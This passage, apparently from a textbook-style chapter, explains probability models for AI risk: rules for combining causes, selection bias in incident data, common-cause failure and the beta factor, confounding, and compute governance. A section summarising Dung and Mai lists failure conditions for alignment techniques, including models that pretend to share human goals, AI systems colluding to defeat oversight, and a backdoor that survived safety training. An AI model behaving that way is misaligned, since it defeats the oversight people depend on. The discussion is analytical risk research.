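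A noisy-AND suits outcomes with several requirements that people can sometimes get round. It inverts the noisy-OR, so each missing requirement has its own chance of preventing the outcome. Suppose that harm has a probability of 0.4 when the gang has both capability and access, and that each missing requirement stops the gang nine times in ten. Otherwise, the gang gets round it, perhaps by hiring a skilled hacker or bribing an employee. The probability of harm is then 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 with one requirement missing and 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.004 with both missing. The experts' figure for the last case was 0.01, and adding a small leak for unrelated attacks would account for most of the difference. The noisy-AND also assumes independence, in that the chance of getting round one requirement doesn't depend on whether the other is missing.

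A modeller can also multiply the risk by a factor for each cause. If capability and access each multiply a 1 percent risk by four, together they raise it to 16 percent. This fails when the starting risk is high, because the same factors would turn 10 percent into 160 percent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out a different drawback of multiplying scores between 0 and 1, which is that a single zero makes the whole product zero. A model with no direct internet access might score zero for access, yet people could still act on what it tells them. Blomaard and colleagues ran into a similar problem with a method that fills in a table by interpolating between its best and worst rows. When they combined the parents' scores with a geometric mean, one parent in its worst state made the whole row as bad as the worst one.

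To keep probabilities below 1, the modeller can multiply odds instead, where the odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. In the gang example, capability alone multiplies the odds by about 4.1, from 1/99 to 4/96. Multiplying by 4.1 once for each factor gives a probability of about 15 percent for a gang with both. To reach the experts' 40 percent, the modeller must add an interaction term, which multiplies the odds by a further 3.9 only when both factors are present. Sienicki and Sienicki illustrate the same kind of formula, with a term for each factor and each pair, but don't estimate any of the terms from data. Ten factors would need 56 numbers: one for the starting odds, ten for the factors and 45 for the pairs.

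Whether two causes "interact" depends on the rule used to combine them. A risk of 15 percent with both present would need an interaction term in a noisy-OR but not in a model that multiplies odds. If an expert says only that two factors don't interact, the modeller still doesn't know which probability to put in the table, so it is safer to ask for the probability with both present.

The last rule caps output at the level the scarcest input allows. Suppose AI assistants let a laboratory design 100 experiments a week instead of ten, but its chips can run only 20. The number of finished experiments doubles instead of rising tenfold. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise note that speeding up one stage of research need not shorten the whole cycle if experiments still wait for compute. The cap also affects policy. Halving the laboratory's chips would now halve its output, but it would have had no effect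 before the assistants arrived, because the remaining chips could still have run all ten experiments a week.

If the inputs are uncertain, the analyst shouldn't apply the cap to their averages. Suppose the laboratory can design either 10 or 30 experiments a week and can run either 10 or 30, with all four combinations equally likely. Both averages are 20, but the laboratory finishes 30 only when both numbers are high, which happens a quarter of the time. It finishes 10 otherwise, so its average output is 15.

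The table compares the rules on the gang example. The noisy-OR and the two multiplication rules use the experts' figures in the first two columns to predict the third. The noisy-AND uses the last two columns to predict the first. The cap uses the figures for neither and both, and treats a gang with only one as if it had neither.

| Rule | Neither | One only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' judgement | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
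| Noisy-OR | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Multiplied odds, no interaction term | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Multiplied risks | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Noisy-AND, no leak | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Cap set by the scarcest input | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.40 |

### How much the choice of rule matters

*Semi-Automatic Quantification of Bayesian Networks for Software Decision Support* (Perkusich, Nunes and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of filling in probability tables for decisions at a software organisation. In Das's method, experts judge only the combinations that seem natural to them, and a weighted sum fills in the rest. In his example of a small company, this reduces the number of rows experts must judge from 125 to 15. The ranked nodes method places each parent on a scale from worst to best and combines the parents with a weighted average, minimum or maximum. The weighted minimum works much like a softened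 version of the cap.

For each decision, both methods used the same graph, evidence and root node probabilities. Both ranked the options that staff had chosen near the top, but the median distance between their probabilities was 0.30 for choosing software features and 0.34 for choosing designs, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a yes-or-no outcome, a distance of 0.30 could mean that one method gives 20 percent and the other 50 percent. Das's method matched the experts' expectations in 13 of 15 test scenarios and the ranked nodes method matched them in eight, but the test covered only one organisation and the expectations were opinions.

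The choice among sensible rules may therefore not matter for finding the largest of several risks, but it does matter to a regulator who must decide whether a risk exceeds 10 percent. The regulator's analyst should fill in the table under at least two rules and ask experts directly about the rows where the answers differ most.

### What observing the outcome does to its causes

As the power outage example showed, learning that a common effect occurred makes its independent causes dependent. The way the causes combine determines the strength and direction of this dependence. Suppose attackers can breach a clinic's records in two independent ways, either of which is enough. In a given year, staff fall for an AI-written email (A) with probability 0.2, and attackers exploit an unpatched server (B) with probability 0.3.

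The probability of a breach is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44. Learning of a breach raises the probability of A to 0.2 / 0.44, or 0.45. Then learning that B occurred returns it to 0.2. If we learn instead that B didn't occur, A must have occurred.

The effect is weaker when neither cause is certain to produce a breach. Suppose each does so half the time, with no leak. A breach then raises the probability of A from 0.2 to 0.49, and learning that B is present lowers it to 0.27. It stays above 0.2 because a breach is more likely when both causes are present than when only B is.

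When two causes reinforce each other, learning that one was present in a case of harm can instead make the other more likely. In the gang example, suppose the gang has the capability with probability 0.2 and, independently, access with probability 0.3. After serious harm, the probability that it had the capability is 0.66. Learning that it had access raises this to 0.71, because harm is much more likely when the two occur together. Two independent causes remain independent among cases of harm if their combined effect on the risk is exactly the product of their separate effects. If the combined effect is smaller, as in a noisy-OR, learning that one cause was present makes the other less likely, and if it is larger, more likely.

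### Reading incident data

The clinics show how large this effect can be in an incident database, which includes only cases where harm occurred. Of 1,000 clinics that match the probabilities above, 440 are breached: 60 with both causes, 140 with only the email and 240 with only the server. Among the 300 breached clinics where attackers exploited the server, 20 percent also fell for the email, compared with all of the other 140. A researcher who saw only the breaches might conclude that securing a server makes staff much easier to trick, although the two are unrelated among clinics in general.

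Epidemiologists call this Berkson's bias. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* describes its classic form, in which two unrelated risk factors appear to make each other rarer because a study includes only hospital patients. Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) write in *Collider scope* that researchers accept that selective samples distort estimates of how common something is, but often assume that the links between factors are unaffected. The example of the clinics shows why that assumption can be wrong.

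The database also can't be used to fill in a conditional probability table. It shows that the email played a part in 45 percent of breaches, but the table needs the chance of a breach after such an email, which depends on how many clinics received one and came to no harm. To estimate that chance, the analyst needs records of blocked attacks and uneventful years. Jackson and colleagues warn in their workshop paper that even the comparison with attacks made without AI will become harder as attackers build AI into their work in less obvious ways. Researchers may then have to measure how well recruited participants perform with and without a model.

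Press reporting adds another layer of selection. Suppose that out of 1,000 cyber incidents, 200 involve AI and 100 are large. Suppose also that AI makes no difference to size, so 20 of the large incidents involve AI. The press covers every incident that is large or involves AI, but only one in ten of the rest. A database built from press reports would then contain 200 incidents with AI, 10 percent of them large, and 152 without AI, 53 percent of them large, so AI would appear to make incidents much less likely to be large.

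An analyst who knows how the press selects its stories can correct for this by counting each small incident without AI ten times, which brings the 53 percent back down to 10 percent. If the press never covered such incidents, weighting could not recover them, and the analyst would need another source, such as insurance claims or a survey of companies.

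## Shared causes: when factors rise and fall together

Many factors in AI forecasts are connected because a shared cause influences several of them at once, unlike the two weaknesses in the clinics, which only looked connected because the database left out the clinics that came to no harm. When a shared cause makes factors rise and fall together, assuming independence understates the probability that all of them occur (an AND) and overstates the probability that at least one occurs (an OR), as the example of humanity's competence showed.

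### All of the steps or none of them

Suppose a cyberattack has three steps, each with a probability of 0.5. If the steps are independent, all three succeed with probability 0.5³ = 0.125, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.125 = 0.875.

Now suppose the attackers' AI model is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that each step succeeds with probability 0.8 if it is strong and 0.2 if it is weak. Each step still succeeds with probability 0.5 overall, but all three now succeed with probability (0.8³ + 0.2³) / 2 = 0.26, and at least one succeeds with probability 0.74.

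| Steps that succeed | Probability if independent | Probability with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.125 | 0.26 |
| one | 0.375 | 0.24 |
| two | 0.375 | 0.24 |
| three | 0.125 | 0.26 |

The attackers complete 1.5 steps on average in both columns, but the shared cause moves probability from the middle rows to the top and bottom ones. An AND gate over the steps is satisfied only in the bottom row, where every step succeeds, and the probability of that row doubles. An OR gate is satisfied in every row except the top one, where no step succeeds. The probability of the top row also doubles, so the OR probability falls. The effect grows with the number of steps. Ten steps of this kind would all succeed with probability 0.001 if they were independent and 0.054 with the shared cause, which is about 55 times as high.

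How widely the cause is shared also matters. Suppose 100 gangs each attempt the three steps. If each gang has its own model, strong or weak independently of the others, about 26 gangs will get through, and the chance that 40 or more do is well below 1 percent. If all the gangs use the same model, either about 51 get through or about one does. The average is still 26, but the chance of 40 or more is now nearly one half. A ministry that planned for the average, with enough emergency staff for 30 attacks, would then be short of staff nearly half the time.

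A shared cause can also make two factors less likely to occur together. Suppose a developer can fund only one of two safeguards properly. The funded one fails with probability 0.02 and the other with probability 0.18. Someone who doesn't know which was funded should give each a 0.1 chance of failing, but both fail with probability 0.02 × 0.18 = 0.0036, about a third of the 0.01 that independence would imply. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) describes a similar effect in engineering. If one of two backup systems tends to respond first, it takes most of the wear, so the two may be less likely to fail together than independence suggests.

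### Where shared causes come from

General model capability is the obvious candidate for a shared cause in AI risk, since it affects every step of an attack. It also helps defenders, so an analyst who connects it only to the attackers' steps will overstate its effect on risk.

Compute is another shared cause, as in the earlier example of two dangerous capabilities. Competitive pressure may matter just as much. A developer afraid of falling behind might cut testing short, skip an expensive safeguard and release a model early. A graph with three unconnected nodes for these would represent them as independent.

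The minimal cut sets of a fault tree are a good place to look for shared causes, because a cause that triggers every event in a cut set can produce the disaster by itself. In the hospital example, one cut set consisted of failed backups and a stolen password. If the same contractor runs the backups and the email filter, the contractor's bankruptcy could cause both events.

### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

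Engineers call this problem common-cause failure. They have studied it since the 1970s because it undermines one of their main defences, installing duplicates of important components. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, divide the shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor, the property that exposes several components to the root cause. For example, if one technician miscalibrates two pressure sensors, both may miss a dangerous rise in pressure. The miscalibration is the root cause, and having the same technician is the coupling factor. Other coupling factors include the same design, software, procedures or location.

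An analyst who has data on a specific shared cause can add that cause to the fault tree as a basic event. The most common method for the remaining causes is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. In this model, β is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. A component with failure rate λ has shared failures at rate βλ and independent failures at rate (1 − β)λ.

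Suppose two safeguards each fail with probability 0.1, and a fifth of those failures are shared. The shared cause has a probability of 0.02, and each safeguard fails for its own reasons with probability 0.08. So:

P(both fail) ≈ 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0264

Independence would give 0.01. The gap widens as the analyst adds more safeguards of the same kind:

| Safeguards | All fail if independent | All fail if a fifth of failures are shared |
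|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.020 |

Adding safeguards beyond the second barely helps, because the shared 0.02 stays the same however many there are. Reducing the sharing would be better. Rausand and Lundteigen recommend keeping components physically separate, using different types of component, and simplifying the design so that hidden connections are easier to find.

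A β of 20 percent is high by engineering standards. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, gives a β of 0.5 to 5 percent for units that process signals and 1 to 10 percent for sensors and for devices that act on the signals. Humphreys's older checklist, from 1987, allows up to 30 percent and gives the most weight to operating procedures. These numbers rest heavily on judgement. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that the IEC scores seem arbitrary and that improving a plant in one or two respects may leave its β unchanged.

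The model also assumes that a shared cause disables every component, which suits identical sensors better than AI safeguards. For example, a cleverly worded prompt might fool two automatic filters but not a human reviewer. Nobody has decades of failure records from which to estimate β for AI, either.

### Do AI alignment techniques fail together?

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined whether different alignment techniques would fail under the same conditions. AI developers increasingly rely on defence in depth, stacking several imperfect protections. If ten safeguards each fail with probability 0.1 and their failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail is one in 10 billion. If they always fail together, it is 0.1, ten times that of a single safeguard that fails with probability 0.01. By the beta-factor formula, the ten safeguards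 are more reliable than the single one only if less than about a tenth of their failures are shared.

Dung and Mai chose seven techniques:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): people rate a model's answers, and training favours the kind they rate highly.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF): an AI system does some or all of the rating, guided by written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor.
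- Debate: two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
- Representation engineering: researchers find the internal activity that goes with a concept such as honesty, and adjust it.
- Scientist AI: a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but doesn't pursue goals.
- Iterated amplification: a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the combined results.

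They then asked, from the literature and their own reasoning, whether each technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under each of seven conditions:

- Cost: developers can't or won't accept the expense or lost performance that safety requires.
- Leaps: AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps.
- Deception: models learn early in training to pretend to share human goals.
- Collusion: AI systems work together to defeat oversight.
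- Spillover: narrow training causes broad misbehaviour, as when researchers trained models to write insecure code.
- Judging: checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Generalisation: what a model learns from alignment training leads to dangerous behaviour in new situations.

In the table, "yes" means that the technique can fail under that condition.

| Technique | Cost | Leaps | Deception | Collusion | Spillover | Judging | Generalisation |
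|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

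RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have identical rows, and RLHF differs from them only on collusion. All three take a model that has already learned most of its abilities from a large amount of text and adjust it with feedback. Rausand and Lundteigen would call this shared training method the coupling factor. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these three alone carries high risk. They also cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which three standard training methods, used together, failed to remove a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger).

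Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of the failure conditions that affect the other techniques, but they reduce performance so much that private companies are unlikely to adopt them for fear of falling behind. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects could pursue them instead. They also see promise in combining debate with representation engineering, since generalisation is the only failure condition the two share. Generalisation affects six of the seven techniques, so they rank it among the most pressing research problems.

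A less reliable safeguard can reduce risk more than a more reliable one if its weaknesses differ from those of the safeguards already in place. Suppose a developer already has a safeguard that fails with probability 0.1. Adding one that fails with probability 0.05, but only when the first does, lowers the chance that both fail to 0.05. Adding one that fails independently with probability 0.3 lowers it to 0.03.

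Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and some entries in their table are doubtful. They write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but mark it as safe from both in the table. They also describe leaps in capability as a way for Scientist AI to fail, but the table entry is "unclear". They left out monitoring, safety testing and governance, which may fail for other reasons. A developer also can't simply combine all seven techniques, because debate and iterated amplification assume that a model learns its abilities and its alignment in the same process, and developers don't usually train models that way now.

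A shared "yes" in the table also doesn't show how strongly two techniques' failures are correlated, which depends on how likely the condition is and how badly each technique copes with it. For example, suppose early deception has a probability of 0.1, and that two techniques each fail with probability 0.9 if it occurs and 0.01 if it doesn't. Each then has about a 0.1 chance of failing, and both fail with probability 0.081, about eight times what it would be if the failures were independent. If early deception had a probability of 0.001, the table would be the same, but both would fail with probability 0.0009.

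### Correlated events and correlated errors

Failures that are unconnected in operation can still need the same correction, because the analyst's estimates of them share the same error. Suppose two safeguards have the same new design, and the analyst thinks the design's failure probability is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.19, an average of 0.1. Whatever the true figure, one safeguard's failure doesn't affect the other. Multiplying the averages gives a probability of 0.01 that both fail. But the same unknown figure applies to both safeguards, so the probability is actually (0.01² + 0.19²) / 2 = 0.0181.

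Nuclear engineers call this state-of-knowledge correlation. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which has written guidance on the problem, notes that it is also called epistemic correlation. Song and Kim explain in *Model Sensitivity Analysis for the Effect of State-of-Knowledge Correlation* that it arises when analysts have too few failures to study and so pool the data from similar components, assuming that all are equally reliable. Deng (2018) relates the resulting gap to Jensen's inequality, which implies here that the average of a squared number is at least as large as the square of its average.

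Correlated events and correlated errors can raise the probability of joint failure in a single forecast by the same amount, but the analyst has to deal with them differently. A thousand tests of one safeguard would settle whether its failure probability is 0.01 or 0.19, and the correlation between the errors would almost disappear. The tests would not remove the risk from a power supply that both safeguards share. Similarly, if one expert misjudges AI at every step of an attack, asking different experts about different steps reduces that problem, unless they have all read the same optimistic reports, but it doesn't remove any real connection between the steps.

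Errors of this kind are also easy to miss in a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for the inputs. In each run, the analyst should draw the design's failure probability once and use it for both safeguards. Drawing it separately for each would give 0.01 again.

### Remedies and what they cost

The most informative remedy is to add the shared cause to the graph as a node. In the three-step attack, the analyst must then estimate seven numbers instead of three. One is the chance that the AI model is strong, and the other six are each step's chance of success if the model is strong and if it is not. The analyst can then use new evidence about the model to update the result. If tests show that the model is strong, the probability that all three steps succeed rises from 0.26 to 0.51. SaferAI's cyberattack models similarly use benchmark scores as a shared parent of several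 attack steps. But analysts can add only the causes they think of, so a fault tree may still need a beta factor for the rest.

An analyst who can't name the cause can condition each step on the earlier ones. The second step has a probability of 0.68 if the first succeeded, because that success suggests a strong model, and the third has a probability of 0.765 if both earlier steps succeeded. The product is 0.5 × 0.68 × 0.765 = 0.26, as before, and the calculation still needs only three estimates. But people tend to update too little, which is part of the multiple-stage fallacy. An expert who raises the second and third probabilities only half as far as they should go will get 0.19.

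When a model contains quantities such as the number of attacks a year and the damage from each, an analyst can join their distributions with a copula. This is a function that describes how strongly high values of one quantity go with high values of the other, while leaving each distribution unchanged. For two events with probabilities a and b, the copula gives the probability that both happen. The copula for independence gives ab, and the one for the strongest positive dependence gives the smaller of a and b. Others, such as the Frank family, cover the cases in between with a single correlation parameter.

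That parameter is hard to choose. Ferson and colleagues describe two formulas for correlated events, and analysts call the parameter in each a correlation, though the two are defined differently. If two safeguards each fail with probability 0.1, a correlation of 0.2 gives a joint failure probability of 0.028 in the formula based on the ordinary correlation coefficient and 0.011 in the Frank formula. An expert who says "about 0.2" could mean either correlation. The ordinary coefficient also can't always take every value from −1 to 1. For events with probabilities of 0.29 and 0.22, it must lie between −0.34 and 0.83, and an analyst who enters −1 will calculate an impossible joint probability of −0.124.

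The last remedy is to report bounds that hold under any dependence:

- P(A and B) is at least a + b − 1 (or 0, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of a and b.
- P(A or B) is at least the larger of a and b and at most a + b (or 1, if that is greater).

Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 that no tighter bounds are possible without information about the dependence. By the same reasoning, the probability that all the steps in the three-step attack succeed is between 0 and 0.5, and the probability that at least one does is between 0.5 and 1. If the analyst is confident that success at some steps doesn't make success at the others less likely, the ranges shrink to 0.125 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.875. This requires no new estimates, but a range of 0.125 to 0.5 may be too wide to be useful.

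Bounds can still show where dependence matters. Ferson and colleagues take two events with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.002. The chance of at least one lies between 0.002 and 0.003, so assuming independence does little harm. The chance of both lies between 0 and 0.001, and independence puts it at 0.000002, which could be 500 times too low. An analyst with limited time to study dependence should therefore focus on AND gates over rare events, where safeguards usually appear.

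### The case for assuming independence

Modellers can reasonably defend assuming independence anyway, because every correlation is one more number to get from experts who already struggle with simpler questions, and a bad estimate may do more harm than leaving the correlation out. Even Jackson and colleagues, who criticise the assumption, see the effort needed to model dependence well as a reason to keep models small. There is also some support from nuclear engineering, where the US regulator, the NRC, has warned that uncertainties in modelling common-cause failure can lead analysts to overestimate it, which could affect regulatory decisions.

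Whether the defence works depends on how strong the real dependence is. In the three-step attack, the correct answer is 0.26. A modeller who exaggerates the shared cause, using 0.9 and 0.1 in place of 0.8 and 0.2, gets 0.365, and one who underrates it, using 0.7 and 0.3, gets 0.185. Both are closer than the 0.125 from assuming independence. But if the true figures were 0.55 and 0.45, the correct answer would be 0.129. Assuming independence would still give 0.125, while using 0.9 and 0.1 would give 0.365, nearly three times the correct answer.

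Leaving out a weak dependence is sensible, but assuming independence amounts to estimating the correlation at zero. That estimate is hard to believe when several safeguards rely on the same training method, and it makes them look safer than they are.

Often the modeller doesn't need a precise estimate of β, the fraction of a safeguard's failures that are shared. Suppose a regulator will accept two safeguards if the chance that both fail is below 2 percent, and each fails with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, the chance is 1 percent and the safeguards pass. In the beta-factor model, they no longer pass once β exceeds about 0.12. The regulator can then ask experts whether more than about an eighth of the failures would be shared, which is easier to answer than what β is.

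## Layered models from compute through capability to harm

Compute and general capability are shared causes of so many AI risks that modellers often put them at the start of a graph and arrange the other factors in tiers after them. A typical layered model has four tiers:

- inputs, such as compute, data and money
- capabilities, such as skill at finding flaws in software
- deployment and safeguards, meaning who can use the model and what stops them from misusing it
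- harm

In the strict version, arrows run only from one tier to the next, so each tier affects the outcome only through the tier that follows it. This leaves far fewer probabilities to estimate. With three yes-or-no factors in each of the first three tiers and a single outcome, the modeller needs at most 59 probabilities. If arrows could skip tiers, the modeller might need as many as 731.

### What each tier has to pass on

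Each tier must contain all the information from earlier tiers that affects later ones, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose an analyst draws the chain dangerous capability → weak safeguards → harm. The capability exists with probability 0.34, as in the compute example. Developers protect dangerous models better than harmless ones, so safeguards are weak with probability 0.3 if the capability exists and 0.8 if it doesn't. The probability of harm is 0.5 when a dangerous model has weak safeguards and 0.01 otherwise.

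With no arrow from capability to harm, the analyst can enter only one probability of harm given weak safeguards. Averaged over dangerous and harmless models, it is 0.089. The total risk is still correct at 0.060, but the graph puts the risk at 0.034 if the capability exists and 0.073 if it doesn't, when the correct figures are 0.157 and 0.01. The graph therefore implies that a dangerous capability lowers the risk by prompting developers to improve their safeguards. The analyst can fix this without adding an arrow by redefining the middle node as "a dangerous model is in use with weak safeguards".

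### Two graphs with the same forecast

The compute example, C → K → H, is a layered model with one node per tier. It has no arrow from C to H, so in the model compute affects harm only through capability, which is called full mediation. Adding that arrow allows partial mediation, where some of the effect does not pass through capability. For example, plentiful compute can let more people run a dangerous model.

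Let the probability of harm given the capability be 0.22 when compute is plentiful and 0.05 when it is scarce, and keep it at 0.01 without the capability. The first two figures average out to the chain's 0.2, so the forecast doesn't change at all:

| Probability of harm | Without the arrow from C to H | With the arrow |
|---|---|---|
| overall | 0.0746 | 0.0746 |
| if the capability exists | 0.2 | 0.2 |
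| if a policy makes compute plentiful | 0.105 | 0.115 |
| if a policy makes compute scarce | 0.029 | 0.014 |

Keeping compute scarce would remove 61 percent of the risk under the chain and 81 percent under the graph with the extra arrow. A forecaster scored only on whether harm occurred would do equally well with either graph. Records of compute, capability and harm could distinguish the graphs, because with the extra arrow, harm would be more common where compute was plentiful, even among cases with the capability. But serious harms are rare, so there may be too few records to do this.

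When partial mediation looks likely, splitting the compute node into compute for training models and compute for running them often helps. If both are plentiful and the risk is 0.115, restricting only training lowers the risk to 0.1 × 0.22 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.031, and restricting only running lowers it to 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.030. Restricting both lowers it to 0.014. Either restriction alone achieves most of the reduction, so a government that already has one gains much less from adding the other.

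### From a forecast to a decision

An influence diagram adds two kinds of node to a Bayesian network. Decision nodes represent choices that somebody controls, and value nodes represent how good or bad the results are. An arrow into a decision node shows what the decision maker will know when choosing.

Suppose the harm would cost $100 billion, and a limit that keeps compute scarce would cost $5 billion in lost benefits. Without the limit, the expected cost is $7.46 billion on both graphs. With the limit, the total expected cost on the chain is $7.9 billion ($2.9 billion from the harm plus the $5 billion in lost benefits), so the government should not impose it. On the graph with the extra arrow, the total is $6.4 billion, so the government should impose the limit.

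The same arithmetic gives the value of finding out which graph is right. A government that considers the graphs equally likely should impose the limit, at an expected cost of $7.15 billion. If it could find out which is right first, it would impose the limit only if the extra arrow exists, and its expected cost would fall to $6.93 billion. It should therefore be willing to pay up to about $220 million to find out.

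Models of this kind can also help people resolve disagreements. *A Model Based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a decades-long dispute over what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara, California. After a model focused the discussion on specific assumptions and options, 20 of the 22 organisations involved agreed on the same plan. AI may be a harder case. The article notes that one expert on AI risk may give an event a probability of 15 percent and another 80 percent, while weather forecasts seldom differ that much.

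### Confounders, or why seeing is not the same as doing

The policy figures above depend on the assumption that nothing outside the graph affects both compute and harm. If something does, it is a confounder, and we can no longer use cases where compute happens to be scarce to predict what would happen if a government made it scarce.

Imagine 200 countries, where half the governments are lax about cybersecurity and half are careful. The lax governments also tend to allow unchecked data centre construction. The table shows how many countries suffer serious harm.

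| Cybersecurity | Compute plentiful | Compute scarce |
|---|---|---|
| lax | 36 of 90 (40%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| careful | 6 of 30 (20%) | 7 of 70 (10%) |
| all countries | 42 of 120 (35%) | 10 of 80 (12.5%) |

In each group, plentiful compute adds 10 percentage points to the risk. The difference in the bottom row is 22.5 points because most countries with plentiful compute also have lax security. If every country made compute scarce, 30 percent of the lax ones and 10 percent of the careful ones would still suffer harm, so the overall rate would fall from 26 to 20 percent, not to 12.5 percent. The 12.5 percent figure is the right forecast for a country about which we know only that its compute is scarce, but a policymaker estimating the effect of restricting compute has to account for security as a confounder.

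Comparing countries with similar security is called controlling for security. *Regression and Causality* (2020) gives Pearl's rule for choosing what to control for, the back-door criterion. A back-door path connects the factor to the outcome but starts with an arrow into the factor, as in compute ← security → harm. The criterion requires the analyst to block every such path without controlling for anything that the factor affects.

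The analyst may not have to measure every confounder, because blocking each path at one point is enough. *On the Nuisance of Control Variables in Regression Analysis* (2020) gives an example in which one control is enough despite several confounders in the diagram. It also warns against reading the control's own estimate as a causal effect. Among countries with similar compute, lax security adds 20 percentage points to the risk, but its total effect is 26 points (39 percent of lax countries suffer harm, compared with 13 percent of careful ones) because lax governments also allow more compute.

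### Controlling for a mediator

Controlling for capability (K) in the chain C → K → H makes the estimated effect of compute (C) on harm (H) disappear, even though compute raises the risk of harm by making the capability more likely. An analyst who has learned to control for confounders may make this mistake. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) uses diagrams to explain this and other cases in which adding a variable gives a misleading estimate.

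Controlling for a mediator often removes only part of the effect from the estimate. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a primer for physics education researchers, has an example in which X affects Y directly with a strength of 0.35 and through a mediator with a strength of 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.13. The total effect is 0.48, but an analyst who controls for the mediator finds only 0.35.

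In an example from *DoWhy* (2021), a paper on software for causal analysis, a data scientist mistakes a mediator for a confounder and controls for it. The estimated effect is zero, with a narrow margin of error, when the true effect is 10. Only knowledge from outside the data, such as which factor came first, could reveal the mistake, so more data wouldn't help.

Controlling for capability is sometimes the right choice, such as when a regulator wants to know whether limiting compute would still help once a dangerous model exists. The answer is the controlled direct effect, which is the effect of compute with capability held fixed. In the graph with the extra arrow, this effect is 0.22 − 0.05 = 0.17 if the capability exists and zero if it doesn't. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) argues that analysts must settle which effect they want to estimate and what the causal structure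 is before choosing controls.

Even an estimate of the direct effect can be wrong if a confounder affects both the mediator and the outcome. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) warns that an analyst may then find a direct effect where there is none. Suppose the capability appears in every country that has plentiful compute, a strong research community or both. Half of all countries have plentiful compute, and half have a strong research community, independently of each other. Criminal researchers cause serious harm in 20 percent of the countries with a strong community, regardless of compute, and nothing else causes serious harm. Among countries with the capability, those with scarce compute must all have a strong research community, so 20 percent suffer harm. Only half of those with plentiful compute have one, so 10 percent do. Plentiful compute therefore seems to halve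 the risk, although it has no direct effect on harm. This is the same explaining away that misled the researcher with the database of breached clinics.

### Compute as a proxy for capability

Regulators use compute to decide which AI models need scrutiny because it is easier to measure than capability. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls compute a "pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy for AI risk". The paper favours compute thresholds because they are objective and let governments act before a dangerous capability appears. Regulators who use compute this way treat it as evidence of capability, while a government that limits compute treats it as a cause. If developers respond to a limit by finding ways to build capable models with less compute, a small training run becomes weaker evidence that a model is harmless.

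*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several ways to get more capability than the training compute would suggest:

- Developers can let a model use more compute when it answers, for example by reasoning at length or producing several answers and choosing the best.
- They can train a small model to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation.
- They can fine-tune an existing model on new examples, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used to train it originally.

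Better algorithms weaken the link between compute and capability for everyone. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), the compute needed for a given capability falls by an estimated factor of 3 to 60 each year. A small, unmonitored cluster with a thousandth of the compute that a dangerous model needs today would be sufficient after about six years at the slowest rate and in under two at the fastest. Regulators can lower their compute thresholds, and the European Commission can revise those in the EU's AI Act without the full parliament's approval. But lower thresholds won't help if a single consumer graphics chip is enough to train a dangerous model.

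*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures this progress in two ways. It estimates how much less compute a given capability requires each year, which a regulator needs to know when setting a threshold. It also estimates how much more capability a given amount of compute produces each year, which is more useful for estimating P(K given no C), the chance that the capability appears even though compute is scarce.

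Suppose better algorithms raise that probability from 0.1 to 0.4 and change nothing else. In the chain, the total risk rises to 0.097, and keeping compute scarce lowers it only to 0.086, a reduction of 12 percent instead of 61 percent. In the graph with the direct arrow, keeping compute scarce still removes 67 percent of the risk, because it limits how many people can run the model. So the case for limiting compute may come to depend on the cost of running models, which better algorithms can also reduce.

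Researchers need compute to develop better algorithms, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out, so limiting compute may also slow algorithmic progress. If so, compute affects capability both directly and through algorithms. An analyst who estimates its effect by comparing models built with the same algorithms controls for a mediator, and will miss the part of the effect that works through algorithms. If capable models also speed up research on algorithms, the arrows form a loop, which an acyclic graph can't represent.

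### MTAIR: a layered map of the catastrophe debate

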